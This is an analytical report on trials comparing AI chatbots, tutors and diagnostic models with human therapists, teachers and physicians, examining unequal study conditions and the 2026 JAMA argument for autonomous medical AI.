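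People also don't always prefer the fastest help. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which participants could get an AI reply immediately or wait for a human one. Participants were willing to wait significantly longer for the human reply. However, they were choosing only a single message, and someone in a panic at midnight may choose differently.

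A chatbot that is available at all hours also needs staff to supervise it. During the Therabot trial, staff reviewed the chatbot's messages after they were sent. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages. A health service that wants to match the trial's results would have to pay for similar supervision or show that a later model doesn't need it.

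### Nothing, usual care or a weekly therapist

A chatbot can look excellent or useless depending on what it is compared with. If the comparison is with usual care, people in that group get whatever help they would have received anyway, which may be a great deal or almost nothing.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (waiting list) | Is the chatbot better than no new help? | Therabot | Ahead by 3.5 points on depression after 4 weeks |
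| Usual care | Does it add to the help people already get? | Wysa | No clear difference |
| Weekly group therapy | Can it replace a therapist-led group? | Kai | Ahead on anxiety, slightly and uncertainly on depression |
| Individual therapy three times a week | Can it replace intensive therapy? | Friend | Behind on anxiety |

The London trial by Meinert and colleagues tested Wysa, a chatbot that draws on a library of prepared content. The researchers called their control group a waiting list, but both groups began therapy during the study and had almost six sessions on average. Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group ended 0.3 points worse, with an interval from 2.8 points better to 3.4 worse. The researchers had hoped for 480 participants and ended with 46, so they could easily have missed the 2-point benefit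 they were looking for. Improving on six sessions of therapy is also harder than improving on no treatment, so Therabot might have shown a smaller benefit in the same clinics.

The right comparator depends on what a person would otherwise have. According to Dartmouth, the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment, so the waiting-list trial measures the as-deployed gap quite well. The trial is nearly irrelevant to someone who already sees a therapist and needs to know what would happen if they switched to the chatbot or used both.

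None of these trials compared a chatbot with weekly one-on-one therapy, which is what most people will picture when they read that a chatbot works as well as therapy. The Israeli trial's therapy sessions were weekly but treated students in groups, and the Ukrainian trial provided far more sessions than a client would usually get.

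## AI tutors, human tutors and classroom teaching

Researchers who compare tutors can give students a test to take alone afterwards. A long or kindly worded explanation raises the score only if the student learned from it, so judges' preference for long replies matters less than in the counseling studies. Conditions still differ, most obviously when one student has a tutor to themselves and another shares a teacher with a whole class.

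In 1984, Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring could raise results by as much as two standard deviations, which would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of untutored ones. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments found much smaller effects. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, the review put the benefit of human tutors at 0.79 standard deviations and that of step-based software, which responds to each line of a student's working, at 0.76. VanLehn (2012) contrasts step-based software with programs in which students solve a problem on paper and enter only the answer. Those programs raised results by just 0.31 standard deviations. The untutored students were still taught the same content, according to the abstract quoted in *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013). Software from before ChatGPT had therefore nearly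 matched human tutors, so feedback at every step may matter more than whether a person or a program gives it.

### The Harvard physics trial

Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with their own teaching in a Harvard physics course in fall 2023 and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes their crossover design. In the first week, one group learned about surface tension in class while the other studied it at home with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT. The groups swapped the next week for a lesson on fluid flow. All 194 students had one lesson of each kind, so differences between students are unlikely to explain the result.

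The AI lesson was compared with a demanding alternative, an active learning class. Students in the class worked on problems together and got feedback from the instructor instead of listening to a lecture. According to preprint figures cited by Liang in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, median scores on a six-point test started at 2.75 and reached 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson, so students gained more than twice as much with the AI. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025) reports that the AI's lead was 0.63 standard deviations after adjustment for earlier scores.

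The AI lesson also took less time, with a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 for the class. Liang, who works on AI tutors, doubts that the two figures are comparable. The 60 minutes are the assumed length of the class, including any time students spent waiting or distracted, while time on the AI platform ranged from 32 seconds to 211 minutes. Slower students could work well beyond the length of the class, which may have raised the average score.

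Much of the teaching was the same in the AI-tutored and classroom lessons, and in effect the same teacher planned both. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that students worked on the same activities, and that Kestin gave the AI tutor the feedback notes for the class along with the correct solutions. The tutor's instructions were to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem first.

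Students at home also had the tutor's full attention, set their own pace and worked alone, whereas in class they shared an instructor, kept to the timetable and worked in groups. The Center for Engaged Learning's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, a bibliography entry, describes the trial as interesting because it tries to isolate the medium of teaching. But attention, pace, group work and location changed along with the medium, and each is a possible confounder.

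The table shows what the trial covered, with median scores after the lesson.

| | One-to-one | Group |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.5 | Not tested |
| Human | Not tested | 3.5 |

The students who reached 4.5 with the AI had both a different teacher and a different format from those who reached 3.5 in class. If human tutors working one-to-one would also have brought students to 4.5, the format explains the whole lead. If students with those tutors would have reached only 3.5, the AI was the better teacher.

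VanLehn's figures support the first explanation. Human tutors raised results by 0.79 standard deviations over untutored instruction, so an individual tutor of any kind might well have produced a lead like the AI's 0.63. The comparison is rough, because an active-learning class is probably harder to beat than much of the instruction in VanLehn's review. Miller told the Gazette that well-prepared students can be bored in class while others struggle to keep up, and that the AI tutor's ability to support both was "probably the biggest thing." A human tutor could also support both, so her account points to the format too.

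The result is therefore better evidence that individual tutoring beats group teaching than that AI beats teachers. It is still useful to a university, because a university can't hire a tutor for each of 194 students and would have to choose between the chatbot and the class. But it is an optimistic estimate of the gap between them in ordinary use, because the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom. Kestin told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the result was no argument for replacing human interaction, and that AI was better at introducing a topic than at giving help that depends on knowing the student.

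### Two kinds of tutor in one chat window

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), researchers from Google and the math platform Eedi compared AI with human tutors instead of a class. Their trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The pupils answered multiple-choice questions topic by topic and received help if they got the first question on a topic wrong. For 91 pupils, the help was a prewritten hint. For the other 74, it was a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat either to one of 17 experienced teachers working alone or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with one of the same teachers supervising. The supervisor could send, edit or replace every message LearnLM drafted.

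| Help after the wrong answer | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The supervisors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The paper's headline figure of 76.4% also includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. A later check of all the drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

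LearnLM probably had an advantage on the next topic, but this is less certain than the researchers' phrase "clear advantage" suggests. Its lead was 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, and the researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

The next-topic results also exclude chats after which the pupil didn't start the next topic on the same day. They include about 75% of chats with a human tutor alone and 70% of those with LearnLM. If the two shares had been equal, the results would include about 20 more LearnLM chats. In the extreme case where all 20 pupils got the next question wrong, LearnLM's unadjusted lead would shrink from 5 points to about 1. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since some pupils may have run out of lesson time.

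The shared chat window avoids several problems of the Harvard trial. Human and AI tutors both gave one-to-one help by typing, during the same school lessons and for the same sort of mistake. The screen looked identical in either case, so pupils' beliefs about AI could hardly favor one side. The platform chose the tutor at random for each chat, so the same pupils worked with both kinds.

Human supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, most often to adjust the pace and sometimes to correct the tone or refer to an earlier chat, so pupils learned from a teacher and a model working together. SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* takes the results as a sign that AI can be reliable "on its own", but the trial had no group taught by an unsupervised model. Without supervision, LearnLM might have done worse, or it might have done about as well, since the supervisors seldom rewrote a message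 completely.

The human tutors may also have been short of time, because they often handled several pupils at once. They switched between supervising LearnLM and tutoring alone within the same hour, so the researchers could not measure the workload of each task separately. In a simulation after the trial, some tutors played pupils and started a new chat every minute until a colleague could no longer keep up. Colleagues working alone managed an average of 2.3 chats at once, and those with LearnLM managed 3.5. Chats with LearnLM lasted longer (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), but tutors using it still completed an estimated 41 an hour, compared with 35 for tutors working alone.

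A tutor who writes every message to two or three pupils has less time to think about each one than a tutor with a single pupil, so some of LearnLM's lead could come from relieving that pressure. But the trial may have understated the lead, because some tutors said they picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM and may have used them when tutoring without it.

A Stanford trial suggests that AI assistance helps weaker tutors most. The SCALE Initiative describes the tool, Tutor CoPilot, as offering a human tutor three possible replies to choose from or edit. Among 1,000 elementary school students, those whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to 9 points for students whose tutors were less experienced or had lower ratings.

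### An hour with a chatbot or an expert

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared human tutors with AI tutors working without a supervisor, under conditions closer to equal than in most such studies. Students prepared for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. They took a 27-question test in either math or verbal reasoning and reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes. They then spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. The human tutors had written GRE questions professionally or had at least five years' experience teaching for the exam. The 13 AI tutors were general-purpose models with simple instructions.

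The AI and human tutors each had one hour with one student, started from that student's mistakes and never saw the second test. Their conditions still differed, because the AI tutors typed while the human tutors spoke on video calls. But each side worked in its usual medium, unlike the doctors in the AMIE study, who had to type.

Compared with the videos, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points and human tutoring by 7.0. In the direct comparison, which adjusts for a few more differences, AI tutoring raised scores by 0.58 points less than human tutoring, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero, the margin Northcutt and colleagues had set for equivalence.

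That margin is generous, because an AI tutor that fell 4 points short of the human tutors would provide less than half of their benefit over the videos. The actual result is considerably better, since even at the unfavorable end of the interval the AI tutors provide about 70% of the human benefit. They were 0.88 points ahead in math, where they met the test for equivalence, but 2.19 points behind in verbal reasoning, where they did not.

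The study includes only 140 sessions with human tutors, compared with 2,139 with the AI, and only nine human tutors taught each subject. The overall result held when the researchers left out each human tutor in turn, so it did not depend on any one of them. However, a simpler check that did not adjust for starting scores failed to establish equivalence in either subject. Handshake AI, whose platform supplied the students, also funded the study.

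The researchers excluded 186 AI sessions in which students hardly took part, for example by sending fewer than three messages, and they describe no equivalent rule for the human sessions. The exclusions could have made the AI look better by removing students it failed to engage. But when Northcutt and colleagues put nearly all of those sessions back, the AI's deficit shrank from 0.58 to 0.43 points.

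The paper reports that in five of seven topics, such as geometry and reading comprehension, the best AI tutor beat the human average. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the best of 13 AI tutors will often come out ahead by luck. If all 13 and the human tutors were equally good and their averages equally noisy, at least one AI tutor would be ahead in any given topic about 93% of the time, which works out to an average of six or seven of the seven topics.

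The study had no group that practiced GRE questions without a tutor, so some of the benefit in both groups may come from the practice rather than the tutoring. In math, students who got more practice problems right also improved more, and students whose AI tutor replied faster tended to send more messages and get more problems right. Fast replies may therefore be part of what makes an AI tutor effective, but these are associations, not experimental results.

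Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that, in a British study, AI taught math quickly and mostly accurately but less effectively than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) says one tool had difficulty giving students good feedback. Poor feedback is a weakness in the teaching itself, so a better model might fix it but better conditions would not.

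*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four small studies of surgical trainees practicing on simulators. Experts rated technique slightly higher among trainees with AI tutors than among those with human instructors, but the reviewers had little confidence in this result. Trainees with AI tutors also reported more unnecessary mental effort.

### Patience and the students who don't use it

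Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, writes that AI tutors offer "infinite patience" without judging the student. Miller similarly says in the Harvard Gazette (2025) that students can ask an AI tutor as many questions as they like without fear of being judged. A model can explain fractions for the sixth time in the same tone as the first, while a teacher may sound irritated, and a student who notices may stop asking.

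This is a structural advantage, but the tutoring trials hardly test it, and the studies of single counseling replies hardly did either. Most experts can stay patient with one student for an hour, and the LearnLM chats lasted only minutes.

In the UK trial, LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had found the right answer. One tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Of the changes that supervisors made to drafts, 44.3% adjusted the pace, typically to let a pupil move on. Good teaching includes knowing when to stop, so the ability to continue without tiring may make a model a worse tutor.

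An AI tutor's patience also doesn't help a student who never opens the program. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Although the schools set time aside for it, nearly half of the children assigned to use it on their own never opened it. The others averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week, which would come to between one and three hours over a 36-week school year. As with therapy chatbots, students may use a program very little even when it is always available.

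Some children in these trials had an adult beside them to keep them engaged, not to teach. They used the platform for 1 to 4 minutes more each week, which was still very little. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* cites research suggesting that students attend more and learn more when they keep the same human tutor. A tutor who expects a student on Tuesday gives that student a reason to turn up, which is also a structural advantage, but for the human. The Harvard trial largely removed this advantage by supervising the home sessions, and StudentBench largely removed it by paying students $50 to complete theirs.

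The benefits are often smaller where students have more freedom. *One Click Away* followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some used the learning site Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, during their existing remedial math sessions. They gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the researchers estimate 0.14 for a student who took part actively all year. Low use therefore explains part of the gap between these gains and Harvard's 0.63. The tests also matter, because the Harvard students answered questions about the lesson they had just had, while the Tennessee figures measure general math achievement. In *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, Potkalitsky similarly attributes the gains in the strongest studies partly to extra study time and practice that closely matches the test.

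The result also depends on what the AI tutor is compared with. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor with pupils' ordinary revision for school science exams in England. Pupils with the tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. This suggests the tutor is useful for pupils who would otherwise revise alone, but the study did not compare it with a teacher. Nearly a third of the pupils missed the final test, and more of those without the tutor missed it than those with it.

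An AI tutor can even do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a US university, in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity in the online course system by 0.90. The lower grades suggest that many students were learning less. The drop in activity alone could be harmless, since students might visit the course pages less because the tutor answers their questions.

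How students use the AI probably accounts for some of these differences. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) examined the records of 11,406 college students and classed 10.4% of their sessions with an AI tutor as shallow, with much copying and pasting. Students who used the tutor this way tended to keep doing so. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave randomly chosen undergraduates access to AI while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. A week later, those who had used it as a tutor still did better on a test without AI, but the benefit had faded for those who had let it write for them. The students chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have been more likely to use it as a tutor.

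An AI tutor's instructions can discourage copying. Harvard's tutor, for example, was instructed to give away only one step at a time. AI tutoring can increase or decrease students' effort. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle school students, those with AI help moved more slowly through their math practice and tried fewer questions, but got more of them right. The slower pace would be a good sign if students were thinking through their mistakes, but not if they were waiting for the next hint.

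## The 2026 argument that AI alone outperforms physicians

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that AI working alone will probably soon give better care than physicians, including physicians who use AI. It bases this argument on many of the medical studies covered so far. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the virtual clinic Curai Health.

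They reviewed studies published since January 2024 and concluded that language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists these as gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests within a budget, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for such tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

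Vinod Khosla has invested in both OpenAI and Curai Health, so he stands to gain if health systems accept the argument. The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's thesis plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, a financial interest gives readers a reason to check which studies the essay left out. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay's authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but it also applies to some of the essay's best results, which come from GPT-4 and o3, models that have since been replaced.

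### Which conditions were equal

The table sorts the main evidence that the authors cite in the essay or in their later defense of it.

| Evidence | What was equal | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases (GPT-4) | Case text and scoring | Physicians had one hour for up to six cases |
| Hard published cases (Microsoft's system) | Cases and simulated patient | Physicians had no references |
| Simulated consultations (AMIE) | Actors, chat window and time limit | Physicians were not used to interviewing by text |
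| Real urgent care visits (Cedars-Sinai) | Patients | Physicians also had a video call, and judges knew which advice was the AI's |
| Insulin dosing at home | Random assignment of patients | Probably how often someone could adjust the dose |

None of these comparisons had fully equal conditions, and only the last two involved real patients. The essay appeared two months before Microsoft published its results for doctors who could use references, which reduced the system's lead by about a quarter.

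The authors also cite a study in which o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The difference in cases can't explain the gap, because even if o3 had been right about all 75 cases outside the subset, it would still have been right about half of those within it.

The authors' evidence on gathering information comes from AMIE's typed consultations. Specialists rated AMIE favorably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases and the physicians in 50%. In Google's later pilot, however, most of AMIE's lead in history-taking disappeared when the doctors could speak, so typing probably accounts for much of this gap.

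### When a physician overrules the AI

The essay's most disputed claim is that keeping a physician involved will make care worse. This claim rests largely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. This is weaker support for the claim, because it doesn't show that adding a physician made the results worse.

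Emanuel explained the reasoning to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. The more accurate the AI is, the more likely it is that a physician who overrules it is making a mistake. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, r the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the physician spoils. Then

accuracy together = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

and the physician improves on the AI only if r / s is greater than a / (1 − a). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the physician must be more than four times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. With one that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19.

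A hypothetical physician who corrects 30% of a system's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers would raise the accuracy of the 80% system to 82% but lower that of the 95% system to just under 92%. Emanuel's reasoning is therefore sound as long as physicians' habits stay the same.

The authors give two reasons to expect little improvement in those habits. About three quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust advice from algorithms, and experts distrust it most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose some of the skill they need to check it, as has already happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

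But working conditions also affect how well physicians supervise AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the scholar Price's argument that rushed clinicians have little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. Toro-Tobon's *Clinician in the loop* (2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's advice may lead to unnecessary treatment, but overruling it requires extra documentation and a justification for skipping the biopsy, so a busy doctor has an incentive to accept.

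Some of the loss in accuracy from involving a physician could therefore come from the conditions doctors work under. Doctors with more time, or with a tool that shows its evidence, might correct more errors and spoil fewer right answers. They might still do worse than a very accurate AI, since a ratio of 19 is hard to reach. Toro-Tobon agrees with Emanuel that clinicians are not a reliable failsafe, but concludes that developers are shifting responsibility for safety onto doctors.

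Comparing physicians who use AI with AI alone can also make it look as if the AI harmed their performance when it didn't. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but no lower than physicians working without it.

### Objections from physicians

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, was among the essay's main critics. Landymore (2026) reports two of his objections in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*: that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusions.

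A simulation can still be blinded, as in the AMIE study, whose actors did not know whether they were chatting with the AI or a physician. The more serious problem with simulations is that the patients are not actually ill. The cardiologist Eric Topol made that point when he wrote that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven". Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blames on the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment.

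Whyte also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Both arguments are about responsibility and could be right even if the essay is correct about accuracy.

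In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects that most of the evidence measures steps in care, such as following a guideline, rather than whether patients get better. His example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which the tool improved ratings but did not clearly reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to be careful with ratings, but the trial tested AI as an adviser to clinicians, so it can't show how AI would do alone.

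### Members of the public with three chatbots

Whyte's main example of contrary evidence was a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant.

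The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most participants worked through two scenarios. For each, they chose a level of care and named every condition they considered relevant. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the three models.

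| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that they succeeded a little under half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care.

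Part of the 60-point gap in naming conditions arose because the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of chats when they talked with participants instead of reading the scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats and found that 16 participants had left out important details in their first message, though seven of them added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

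The larger loss, of at least 34 points, came between the chat and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions and were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones from the models' suggestions.

The 60-point gap probably overstates the difference in understanding, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, which again favors longer lists. The gap was about 12 points for choosing a level of care, where only one answer was allowed. That choice also matters more for a patient, and the models alone got it wrong more than 40% of the time.

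Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. This is a reason for caution about studies that simulate patients this way, including those of MIRA and Microsoft's system. It applies less directly to AMIE, because human actors played the patients in that study.

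The study did not include physicians, so it doesn't contradict the claim that AI diagnoses better than they do. It shows that a model's knowledge may not reach the person using it. The researchers collected the data in 2024 and say it is unclear whether newer models would help users more or only widen the gap between how the model performs alone and how people perform with it.

### Patients and go-betweens

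*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler to the physician Robert Wachter's criticism of the essay. Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when it receives "a curated set of facts", but he had cited Bean and colleagues as evidence that patients don't know which facts matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the study's participants were describing someone else's illness, not their own. One participant reported the worst headache of the patient's life as a bad headache, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a person in that much pain would have said so.

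That is a reasonable criticism, and it could explain part of why information was lost before it reached the model. But the participants also had an advantage over real patients, because they had a written summary of every relevant symptom. A real patient has to notice and remember their symptoms, perhaps while frightened.

AMIE's actors were also go-betweens, since they presented someone else's case, yet AMIE still gathered good information from them. The results more likely differ because Google trained AMIE to interview patients, whereas Bean and colleagues used general-purpose chatbots and left people to decide what to mention. This supports Emanuel and Baker-Butler's view that AI can take a good history, but not their explanation of why the chatbots failed. An autonomous system would also give its own diagnosis instead of leaving the user to choose from several, which might prevent much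 of the second loss.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best counterexample is the Cedars-Sinai study, in which the AI questioned real patients itself. It shows that an AI can learn enough from patients directly, at least for a few common complaints. They also cite the study as evidence that physicians did worse despite having the AI's advice, but nobody knows how many of the physicians had read that advice.

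### Patients who would otherwise wait

An advantage that comes entirely from availability can still matter a great deal to a patient. In the insulin trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The assistant could probably adjust the dose more often than a doctor, which could explain the difference even if its judgement was no better. A clinic that telephoned every patient several times a week might do as well, but few clinics can, so patients still benefit from the assistant.

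Bean and colleagues came close to testing what a chatbot adds for someone with no doctor available, because their control group used the sources people have at home. Search engines are also available at any hour, so the chatbots had no advantage in availability, and they did not help people choose the right level of care. The insulin assistant had a narrower task and probably prompted patients for the information it needed. Access to a model seems to help most when the system, rather than the patient, determines what information is relevant.

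Patients who can already see a doctor need stronger evidence before giving that up. It needs to show that AI outperforms physicians who have references and a reasonable amount of time, on cases that nobody has organized beforehand. Outperforming hurried doctors on written cases doesn't show this.

### Which premises survive

The premise that AI leads in diagnosis holds for cases that someone has already put together, because differences in references or medium can't fully explain so large a lead. The claim that AI is better at gathering information is weaker, because much of AMIE's lead came from making doctors type. For managing chronic disease, the insulin trial supports a benefit to patients but doesn't show that the AI has better judgement than physicians.

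The claim that physicians lower performance holds only where the AI is clearly more accurate and the physician can't tell which of its answers are wrong. In medicine, the evidence for this comes mostly from simulated tasks, and nobody has shown in a working clinic that patients do better when the AI works without a physician.

The 2030 forecast is a weaker claim than the rest of the argument. It covers only "some" workflows, and adjusting insulin doses without a doctor would count as one. Owens reports that autonomous AI care is about to begin in Utah. The forecast could come true for a few narrow tasks even if physicians with AI remained the better choice for most patients.

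## How to design a comparison under equal conditions

None of the comparisons behind the *JAMA* essay had fully equal conditions, though better designs could have removed many of the differences. Psychologists have long faced similar problems when they compare adults with infants, or people with other animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their methods to AI.

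### Performance and competence

Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies a puppet show in which some objects floated, the babies stared longer at those objects, which suggests they knew that objects fall.

In other cases the difference turns out to be real. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so something besides its vocal tract keeps a chimpanzee from learning a language.

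A doctor who scores badly in a typed interview may know as much as the model but type slowly, or might miss the diagnosis in a spoken interview too. To find out which, Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each side a different task that tests the same ability.

Each method has changed how researchers interpret some result. Changes to a photograph of a cat that are too small for people to see can make an image program label it a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a simulated human retina first, the changes needed to fool the programs became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistake. In another experiment, people labeled meaningless patterns using only the labels available to the program, and they chose the program's label more often than chance would predict. But one difference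 remained, because nine image programs could barely tell whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

In medicine, a comparison can match a doctor's short appointment by giving the model a word limit, and match the model's chat window by withholding the physical examination from the doctor. It can also let the doctor speak while the model types, which the first AMIE study did not do. This gives them different tasks, which can be fairer than giving them the same one.

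Firestone is mainly interested in whether machines see as people do, and competence matters most for that question. A clinic also cares about performance, because its patients get what the doctor actually writes.

### What to record about the people

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend testing people and machines on the same items, running a small pilot first, and limiting the number of items so that fatigue doesn't lower the human score. The limit doesn't apply to studies of tiring work, where fatigue is part of the question. They also recommend paying participants a fair wage and reporting how long people took as well as how many answers they got right.

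Cowley and colleagues had 134 people sort computer-made objects into classes. Participants had seen five examples of some classes and one of another. An algorithm can store every example perfectly, so they showed people blurred copies as reminders, much as a doctor might have a textbook open. On easy items from the class with one example, people got 95.8% right and the algorithm 54.4%. On hard items from the classes with five examples, the algorithm got 79.6% right and people 71.9%. Cowley and colleagues accept that reminders and similar measures improve a comparison but don't make the two sides equivalent.

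Their payments show how hard it is to get incentives right. They aimed to pay about $15 an hour, but the website they used pays by the task, so they set the rate based on how fast their pilot participants worked. Anyone who hurried still earned more per hour. A doctor paid a fixed fee per answer has the same reason to stop early, even with no time limit.

Many researchers report nothing about time. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline (people's score on the same test), and only one of those stated a time limit.

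Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that human baselines need more rigor and transparency, and used a checklist to review 115 of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, is more specific about conditions. Under this standard, developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

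The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is a 2025 guideline for reporting studies of chatbot health advice. Two studies that followed it were *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, on vegetarian and vegan nutrition, and *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, on problems with patients' field of vision. Both recorded which models they tested, how they accessed them, the dates and the prompts, which lets others repeat the model's side of a study. Both compared chatbots only with one another, so they had no human conditions to report. A study that includes professionals should describe the time, pay and reference materials the professionals had in as much detail as the prompts.

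### Scores at several time budgets

A single time limit gives only one score for each side. A time-budget curve for each side shows how its average score changes as it gets more time. The vertical distance between the two curves is the gap in average score at the same time limit. The horizontal distance is how much longer the slower side needs to reach the same score.

In RE-Bench, a study published by the research organization METR in 2024, human experts and AI agents worked on the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. A study that tested only the two-hour limit would have found a large AI advantage and missed that it disappeared by eight hours.

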